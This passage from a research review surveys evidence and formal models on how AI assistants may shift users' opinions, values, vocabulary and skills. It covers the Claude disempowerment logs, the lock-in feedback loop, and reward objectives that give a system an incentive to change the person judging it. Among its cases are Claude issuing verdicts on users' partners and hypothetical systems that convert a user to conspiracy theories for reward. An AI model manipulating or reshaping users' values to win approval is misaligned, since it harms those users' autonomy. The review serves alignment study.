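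Weeks before the writing task, the second experiment measured people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but Dolan reports that neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Science News's *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, a precaution that may be sensible but that the study did not test.

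People warned that an assistant is biased can't tell from the warning which of its suggestions are wrong. Science News quotes one suggestion, that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. A reader could change her mind about executions because of that sentence without changing her values, if she already thinks the state should obey its constitution. She might be right to do so, even if she knows the assistant leaves out the other side.

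In these experiments, an *attitude* is an opinion for or against something in particular, so it can change with a person's beliefs about the facts. Neither study followed people for weeks afterwards, so the shifts may have been brief. Both studies used deliberately slanted assistants, so they show that a biased writing aid can influence opinions, whether the bias is deliberate or accidental, but not how much ordinary products influence them.

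### Indian writers and American suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used an assistant without any such instructions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write to their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others received short suggestions from GPT-4o. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

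Indian and American essays became more alike when the writers had AI suggestions. The average similarity in meaning between pairs of essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats thousands of pairs as independent, although each essay belongs to many pairs. But other results also suggest that the writing became more alike. A program correctly distinguished Indian from American requests for leave 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. These requests didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country.

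The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. One Indian who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe a festival almost anywhere. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, but nobody who wrote alone did.

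The second writer may pray to Laxmi as devoutly as the first. Accepting a ready-made phrase saves effort, just as the proportional split saved the grain lender an argument. The phrase could matter more if people infer what they care about from what they have written, or if their children learn about Diwali from such texts. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write again without suggestions, so we don't know whether even the change in style lasted.

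At the end of the study, every participant filled in a short version of Schwartz's survey of ten basic values. The researchers used it to confirm that the two countries differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. They could also have tested whether the AI suggestions affected values, because the Indian participants were randomly assigned to write with or without them. But with only 36 and 24 people in these two groups, the comparison would probably have missed any effect smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and an effect that large is implausible after four short pieces of writing.

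### A direct measurement of values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran the closest test so far of how an ordinary assistant affects people's values. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers who had described real dilemmas online. Each dilemma set someone's own interests or ambitions against their ties to other people. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

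Every participant advised on three dilemmas in a single session. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending a choice or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations already present in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

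After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6. The descriptions came from a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers divided its 57 descriptions into three matching sets, so nobody rated the same one twice. They calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social values, such as tradition and care for others. They subtracted each person's average rating so that someone who rated everything higher would not appear to have changed priorities.

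After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values, mainly because they rated achievement and power as more important to them. Their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. Compared with those who read the fixed text, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and the three models had similar effects. Their advice also echoed words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

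By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference had almost disappeared, though a small one may have gone undetected. A shift that fades within minutes is too brief to count as value change, and Rahman and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They think the conversation temporarily gave some values more influence by bringing them to the front of people's minds.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Talking to a model took nearly four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and only the model could raise points that were not in the dilemma. A conversation with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no group that talked to a person. How favourably participants rated the assistant did not predict how much they shifted.

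A brief shift in priorities can still have lasting results if someone makes a major decision during it. Suppose a conversation with an assistant about a job offer leads someone to give her ambitions more weight than usual, and she accepts the offer that evening. She may live with the decision for years, and years in an ambitious profession could change her values in a way that ten minutes with a chatbot would not. Nobody has tested whether the effects of many such conversations add up, or whether people return to their usual priorities after each one.

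### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The best evidence on repeated use suggests that a chatbot can have very little influence over many weeks, even when it is trying to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

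Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and Nikolovski point out that most earlier experiments paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot, whereas in everyday use the topic may rarely come up. This is a good reason not to multiply the effect of a five-minute experiment by the number of conversations people have in a year.

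It is a weaker reason to dismiss an effect on values, because people rarely ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy, but many requests for advice involve a choice between ambition and loyalty, or between keeping a rule and getting a better result. An assistant that consistently favored the same side in such choices would have far more opportunities to influence its users than the chatbot in this trial had. The trial also compared persuasive chatbots with an ordinary one, so it cannot show how users of an ordinary chatbot differ from people who use none.

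No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have followed users of an ordinary, unsteered assistant for weeks and measured their values. The tools for one exist. Rahman and colleagues have a questionnaire that people can take repeatedly, and Velez and Nikolovski have shown that a large trial can run for two months. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and with that many users, even a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would be worth knowing about. Detecting a shift that small would take about 1,600 people with an assistant and 1,600 without, and recruiting people willing to go without might be the hardest part. Researchers would need fewer people if they also measured everyone's values beforehand.

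## AI in everyday use: what observation shows about judgment and language

A two-month trial with thousands of participants is expensive, but AI companies already hold records of millions of ordinary conversations, and anyone can download podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Studies of these records show how people use AI when no researcher has set them a task. Such studies are weaker evidence about causes than trials are, because people decide for themselves whether to use AI and what to ask it.

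### Asking an assistant who is right

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for *disempowerment*. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the paper's sense, a conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act against those values. In its example of a distorted value judgment, a person thinks a forest matters, but pressure they don't notice from an assistant leads them to say that economic needs should come first.

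A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they measured how far users hand moral questions to Claude. At the lowest of four levels, Claude helps people clarify their own values. At the mild level, users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say. At the moderate level, they regularly ask it to rule on right and wrong, such as whether they are a good person. At the severe level, they systematically leave moral judgment to it, and may say that they trust nobody else's ethical guidance.

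AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded mostly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, so the rates are approximate.

Severe cases of each kind of distortion occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Distortion of beliefs, such as confirming a user's delusion, was the most common, at about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

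People who left value judgments to Claude typically asked who was right in a quarrel or whether a partner was treating them badly. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", sometimes assigned each person a percentage of the blame, and told some users to leave. Users rarely objected to these answers.

People can hand over a judgment without changing their values. If an assistant tells the grain lender that her cousin is manipulative, she may only change what she believes about his motives. She might have got an equally firm verdict from her sister. People who ask for a verdict want one, and the study has no comparison with what they would have done without Claude.

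Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but none of distorted value judgments. They point out that people may feel regret later and never return to say so.

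A further limitation is that looking for regret can miss value drift. People who regret a choice still hold the values they went against. Someone whose values had moved towards the assistant's would be content with its verdicts and so would show no regret.

### What users liked, and what increased

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. This was also true where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, ratings were far below average. (Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some distorted value judgments of this kind.)

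These ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered. A user may like a direct answer, and the answer may be good. The rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that asked what she thought.

An assistant trained on what users like might learn to give more verdicts. The researchers tested one *preference model*, a program that developers use in training to score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to choose among them. The chosen replies included about as many disempowering ones as a random selection would have, so the scoring did little to encourage such replies and did not discourage them.

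The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within personal topics, so a shift toward those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase took months.

The people giving ratings may have changed instead. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the remaining rated conversations. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The researchers could not separate these explanations. They looked at each conversation on its own, so the trend does not show that any particular person came to rely on Claude more.

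### Opinions that come back

An assistant that learns from its users might also influence them with their own opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop that could make a whole population think alike. Suppose that slightly more than half of a chatbot's users think a shrinking population would be a good thing:

1. The developer trains a new version on what users write and approve of, so the chatbot leans slightly towards the majority view.
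2. Users ask the chatbot about population and take its answer as an independent opinion, although it is partly their own opinion coming back.
3. Those who agree become more confident, and some who disagreed change their minds.
4. The developer trains the next version on what users write now, and the chatbot leans further.

The mistake is double counting, as when a journalist confirms a rumour with a second source who heard it from her.

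Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show when the feedback loop between users and a chatbot entrenches a mistake. In the model, *a* is the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's opinion, and *b* is the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. With *n* users, confidence is multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b* each time it passes from the users to the chatbot and back. If 100 users and the chatbot give each other a weight of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the returning confidence shrinks on every trip and users' own observations eventually correct their mistakes. If the weights are 0.2, the product is 4, so the returning confidence quadruples on every trip and soon outweighs new observations, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

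Any product above 1 has this result. A chatbot with millions of users may still avoid it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues note. The proof also applies only to questions with a correct answer that users can keep checking. Nobody can measure in this way whether loyalty matters more than ambition, so the proof does not extend to values, although the loop might still reinforce whichever value was more popular at the start.

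The researchers also simulated the loop in text, using a small language model to play both 100 people and an authority that had read all their opinions. The people repeatedly consulted the authority. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure because she had not retired in time. Opinions began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one extreme. The same happened on three other topics.

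These simulated people received no new evidence, never talked to one another, and were told how much to trust the authority. They were also copies of one model, which may agree with one another more readily than people agree with a chatbot. Real users in the trial by Velez and Nikolovski hardly changed their political views over eight weeks, even though the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Fasting and prayer might share a small branch, for example, while fasting and gun control would meet only near the trunk. The more often two randomly chosen concepts meet only near the trunk, the more diverse the messages are.

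The results were mixed. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

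Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity dropped. People may have moved some tasks from one model to the other. A new version might refuse more political questions or be better at a particular task, and either would change what people type without changing what they think. Comparing heavy users with themselves over time accounts for changes in who uses the site, but not in what they use it for. A student who asks for help with three essays on the death penalty has narrowed her topics for the week, but her views on it may not have changed.

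Even if the updates caused the drops, the loop may not have been responsible. A developer could test this by giving some users a version trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical version trained only on older ones.

### Borrowed words

Language models tend to favour common phrases and ideas over unusual ones. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that this is making writing more uniform. Style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and it is harder to infer an author's personality or background from text that a model has written or revised. Sourati and colleagues fear that reasoning and points of view will also converge, because millions of people receive similar suggestions.

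However, writing can become more uniform without the writers themselves becoming more alike. For example, if half the people on a forum let a chatbot polish their posts, the posts will sound alike.

Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers have to find the words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and a later version covers 824,634 largely spontaneous episodes. They had GPT models edit texts written by people to see which words the models used more than people did. "Delve" ranked near the top. They then estimated how often people would have said each of these words without ChatGPT, using a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

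In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was clear for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such acceleration in the use of these words, so the increases probably did not just continue an earlier trend.

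A podcast host may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or an article without ever using a chatbot. Podcast speech can therefore be evidence that chatbots have changed how people speak, but it is weak evidence of their effect on individual users. To test that effect, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

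The experiment shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes. In the podcasts, use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, which shows that people can also drop such words. By then "delve" had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than expected.

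Someone who says "meticulous" instead of "careful" has not changed her values, but words such as "toxic" contain a judgment. A woman who learns from an assistant to call her difficult brother toxic may start to think that she owes him less. None of these studies tested whether that happens. If it does, people may resist it more slowly than they resisted "delve", because a slant in moral advice has no single telltale word. Everyone who uses the same model also gets the same slant, whereas the biases of different friends may offset each other.

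### A lost skill and the choices it closes

People can also lose an ability by relying on AI, and this may change what they choose even if their values stay the same. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

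The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

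The AI system may not be the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that detection could vary with the season.

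A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had not found more growths with AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also did not count growths under five millimetres, which the Polish study did.

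Suppose a doctor's unaided skill declined permanently. She might turn down a job at a rural clinic that had no AI system because she cared as much as ever about finding adenomas. Her hospital might keep paying an AI supplier it disliked. An observer could mistake both decisions for a growing preference for AI. After twenty years with her ledger, the grain lender may likewise no longer be able to keep a dozen debts in her head. If an old friend asks her to lend on trust, as she used to, she may refuse with regret, and he may conclude that she now cares more about exactness than friendship.

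Sharma and colleagues do not regard every lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars can still use satellite navigation to get where she wants to go. The loss matters more if people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on that judgment. Working out for oneself who was right in a quarrel may be such a skill. It is unknown whether people get worse at it when they keep asking an assistant.

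### Following the same people

A record of separate conversations cannot show how a person's values develop. Rahman and colleagues, who found a brief shift in priorities after one conversation, note that the underlying order of a person's values usually changes only over years. Researchers would therefore have to follow the same people for a long time. They would have many regular users to choose from. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day.

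The studies that have followed users so far appear to have measured things other than judgment and language. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It measured well-being, which was lower among people who kept using the chatbots for companionship, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction may not be enough if the people who had changed most were the least likely to reply.

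A study of Chinese university students, *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, examined values more directly. It surveyed students four times and asked about ethical concerns and *moral disengagement*, the habit of excusing conduct one would otherwise think wrong. Students who were more morally disengaged went on to depend more on AI for their work. This suggests that attitudes may influence how people use AI, which makes it harder to show that using AI changes attitudes. If heavy users have different values from other people, they may have had them before they started.

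*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The same researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI, randomly assigning people to daily conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. A person can come to prefer an AI listener because it is available at midnight and still value her friends as much as before. If she stopped caring whether anyone knew her well, her values would have changed.

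Most regular users started using AI before anyone had measured their values. The best baseline would probably come from a long-running household survey that asked people about their values before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and still interviews them. Researchers could add questions about AI use and compare people who had similar values at the start. Someone who was already becoming more ambitious might take a job that required AI, so researchers would want to know whether the AI use or the ambition came first.

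## Formal models of an assistant that changes the person it serves

When developers train an AI system to win approval, they may unintentionally reward it for changing people. Researchers have studied this possibility with mathematical models of an assistant that can alter the person who judges it. Following the same people for years could show whether their values change once they use AI, but not whether training rewards the system for changing them.

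### Training on approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a preference model, also called a reward model. They then train the chatbot to give replies that this model scores highly.

Work on AI alignment usually treats preferences as fixed. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), developers may choose one set of values as a permanent target, or a personalised assistant may serve whatever its user seems to want now. Neither approach allows for changes in the user or in society. If such systems became widespread, they could hold people to values that society would otherwise have abandoned.

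An AI system can earn higher scores by serving people better or by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If people's preferences can change, it can also do so by making them easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

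A reward that a system can raise by changing the person who judges it creates an *influence incentive*. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating this incentive if every *policy* (rule for choosing actions) that maximises it makes the person's way of judging develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects, so an objective can meet it even if the system has no plan to influence anyone.

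### A judge who can change

The standard mathematical model of this kind of training is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, a system observes the state of the world and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

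Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which the reward function can change too. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the outside world, *s*
- the possible states of the person's mind, θ
- the actions open to the system, *a*
- a rule that gives the probability of each new *s* and θ, given the current *s*, θ and *a*
- a separate reward function for each θ

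The fourth part lets the assistant's actions change the person. The fifth allows the same event to have different scores depending on which version of the person judges it.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They define it this broadly because existing methods of learning from feedback cannot reliably tell the three apart. When the grain lender found her cousin's old debt in her book, her θ changed, but she had only learned a fact. A proof about θ is therefore about changes in how people judge, only some of which are changes in values.

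In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each step where the system does nothing and −100 to each step where it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to seeing none. Suppose the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at that moment. Over three steps, conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points and inaction earns 30, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Over two steps, conspiracy theories earn 0 points and inaction earns 20, so the highest-scoring policy is to do nothing.

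The problem remains even if the system always knows Bob's current θ, because Bob also has opinions about situations he is not in. Before his conversion, he would not want to see conspiracy theories even in a future where he would enjoy them. A developer who knows both of his reward functions must still decide which should count. The difficulty is in choosing how to score Bob's whole history, because Carroll and colleagues prove that once this choice is made, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem. It does so by recording the history in the state and giving the whole reward at the end.

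In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, and no formula that uses only the scores can give both answers.

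### A worked example

A columnist is deciding whether to adopt a writing assistant. At present she cares most about finding her own words. If she adopted the assistant, she would come to care more about how many readers she reached, and if she declined, her values would stay as they are. These invented scores show how good each choice is by each set of values:

| | By her present values | By the values she would acquire |
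|---|---|---|
| Adopt the assistant | 4 | 10 |
| Decline it | 6 | 5 |

She should decline according to her present values, since 6 is more than 4, but adopt according to the values she would acquire, since 10 is more than 5.

A developer might try to avoid taking sides by scoring each path by the values the user would hold at the end of it. Adopting then scores 10 by her new values, and declining scores 6 by her old ones. But this method favours adoption by comparing scores based on different values, and it rewards the assistant for changing her values from ones that give adoption 4 to ones that give it 10.

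Another rule allows a change only if it is better by both her present values and the values she would acquire. This rule blocks adoption, because declining is better by her present values. But it protects whatever the default is. If her newspaper had already installed the assistant for everyone and she had to choose whether to remove it, the rule would block removal too, because keeping it is better by the values she would acquire.

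A compromise is to give her present values a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the acquired values the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Adoption then scores 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and declining scores 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*). Adoption scores higher when *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. For example, adoption scores 6.4 and declining 5.6 when *w* is 0.6, but the scores are 5.2 and 5.8 when *w* is 0.8.

### Eight objectives

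Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the columnist, assuming that the scores above are yearly and that the assistant would change her values after one year.

| Objective | Values that count | Result for the columnist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment | Adopt, if the system looks two or more years ahead | Rewards moving her to values that are easier to satisfy |
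| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Adopt | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | Decline | Can lock in her early values |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have held at each moment without the system | Decline | Gives no credit for helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment, with influence ruled out | Decline | Often permits only inaction |
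| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next step only | Decline | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Decline | One objection is enough to block a change |

Initial reward scores outcomes by the person's original values, so it seems to remove any benefit from changing the columnist, but it doesn't work in general. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Asking about his preferences again every month might not help, since each time he would ask for more.

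An assistant that optimizes initial reward can even push people away from the values on which that reward is based. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. According to his initial values, the assistant should encourage him to become a poet and keep doing so however miserable he gets. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the assistant he would still have wanted to be a poet.

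*ParetoUD* is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that another beats under one reward function and at least equals under all the rest. This allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher she might become disagree about which is better, but both agree with her present self that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, Diana and the columnist, ParetoUD recommends doing nothing.

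Doing nothing can also be hard to define. Studies of social media have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in chronological order, random recommendations, another platform's recommendations and no platform. The columnist's alternative to the assistant might be a blank page, a spellchecker or a human editor, and each could affect her values differently.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks over a long period resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles optimizing final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This could help explain why chatbots flatter. RLHF also resembles optimizing myopic reward, because developers usually train a chatbot to get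 a high score for its next reply rather than for a whole conversation. These comparisons are informal and depend on strong assumptions, such as that the system can observe enough to infer each person's θ.

A trained system may also fail to act on an incentive that researchers derive mathematically. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to encourage disempowering replies, but a test of one model on single replies is weak evidence about systems that developers train over long conversations.

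### How far ahead the system looks

Whether training favors influence can depend on the *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up the score. Under real-time reward, the columnist's first year scores 4 with the assistant and 6 without it. Over two years, the total is 14 with the assistant and 12 without it, and the gap grows by four points each year after that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers people who can have only two reward functions, in a world where each action has only one possible result and the change from the first function to the second is permanent. If the person would give a higher long-run average score after the change than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person. Changing someone may lower the scores at first, but that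 loss happens only once, while the higher scores continue.

A short horizon also creates problems, even though the theorem makes it look safer. Clickbait gets clicks but later erodes users' trust, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. A system's real horizon can also be longer than it seems. In 2016, Covington and colleagues described how YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations should, under ideal conditions, produce the policy that a system planning the whole session would choose. They add that real recommenders are messier.

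The theorem shows what a perfect maximiser would do once the scores and the ways people change are known. It doesn't show how easily an assistant can change anyone's values, and the examples use invented numbers. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found faded within minutes, so it would not keep producing the higher scores that the theorem requires.

### One scale for two selves

The columnist's 10 and 6 are comparable only if both versions of her use the same scale. Suppose the person she would become scores everything at half the table's values, giving adopting 5 instead of 10 and declining 2.5 instead of 5. She still thinks adopting is twice as good as declining. But scoring each path by the values it ends in now gives adopting 5 and declining 6, so the recommendation switches to declining. With the weighted sum, adopting now wins only if *w* is below 5/9, instead of 5/7.

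Now suppose she instead subtracts five points from both original scores, giving 5 and 0. Scoring each path by its final values again favours declining, by 6 to 5, but the cut-off for the weighted sum stays at 5/7. The weighted sum therefore works only if both selves agree on how much a point is worth, and scoring by final values works only if they also agree on where zero is. Requiring both selves to approve does not depend on either agreement, because each self only has to say which choice she prefers.

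Ignoring this can lead to absurd results. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who has two possible states of mind and prefers the system to do nothing in both. In the first state, the person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. In the second, the person gives inaction 25 points and influence 20. Influence moves the person into the second state. Over three steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to influence the person twice and then stop, even though the person would have objected in either state. This policy earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, against 15 for doing nothing.

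The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has made the fullest attempt at such comparisons. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he cared about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of his approach, he suggests treating a person in this position as a group of selves with different values. In the book-length version, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), he defends taking a weighted average of their values and asks how much weight past, present and future selves should get.

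One of his examples, Aneri, is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, and the conservation job suits her now. Police work would probably make her value conformity more, and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her today. That last comparison, like comparing the columnist's 10 with her 6, makes sense only on a common scale.

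Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding a common scale. He considers the *zero-one rule*, which gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. The columnist has only two outcomes, so each self gives 1 to the choice it prefers and 0 to the other, and adoption wins if her present values have less than half the weight. But this rule assumes that each self has equally much at stake, so someone who barely cares which option she gets counts as much as someone who cares desperately. Another approach is to find a difference that matters equally to both selves and use it as the unit. An hour of toothache might work if the columnist would dislike it equally before and after, but this is hard to check without already having a common scale.

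Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant advance but raise two problems. A person who sets new weights at every decision may start plans that she later abandons. Her present values may also already take her future into account. If the columnist gave adoption a 4 instead of a 2 because she knew she would come to enjoy it, adding the 10 would count some of that enjoyment twice. A practical difficulty is that if an assistant learned the scores by asking her, she could block adoption by claiming it was worth −20, and her future self could exaggerate in the other direction.

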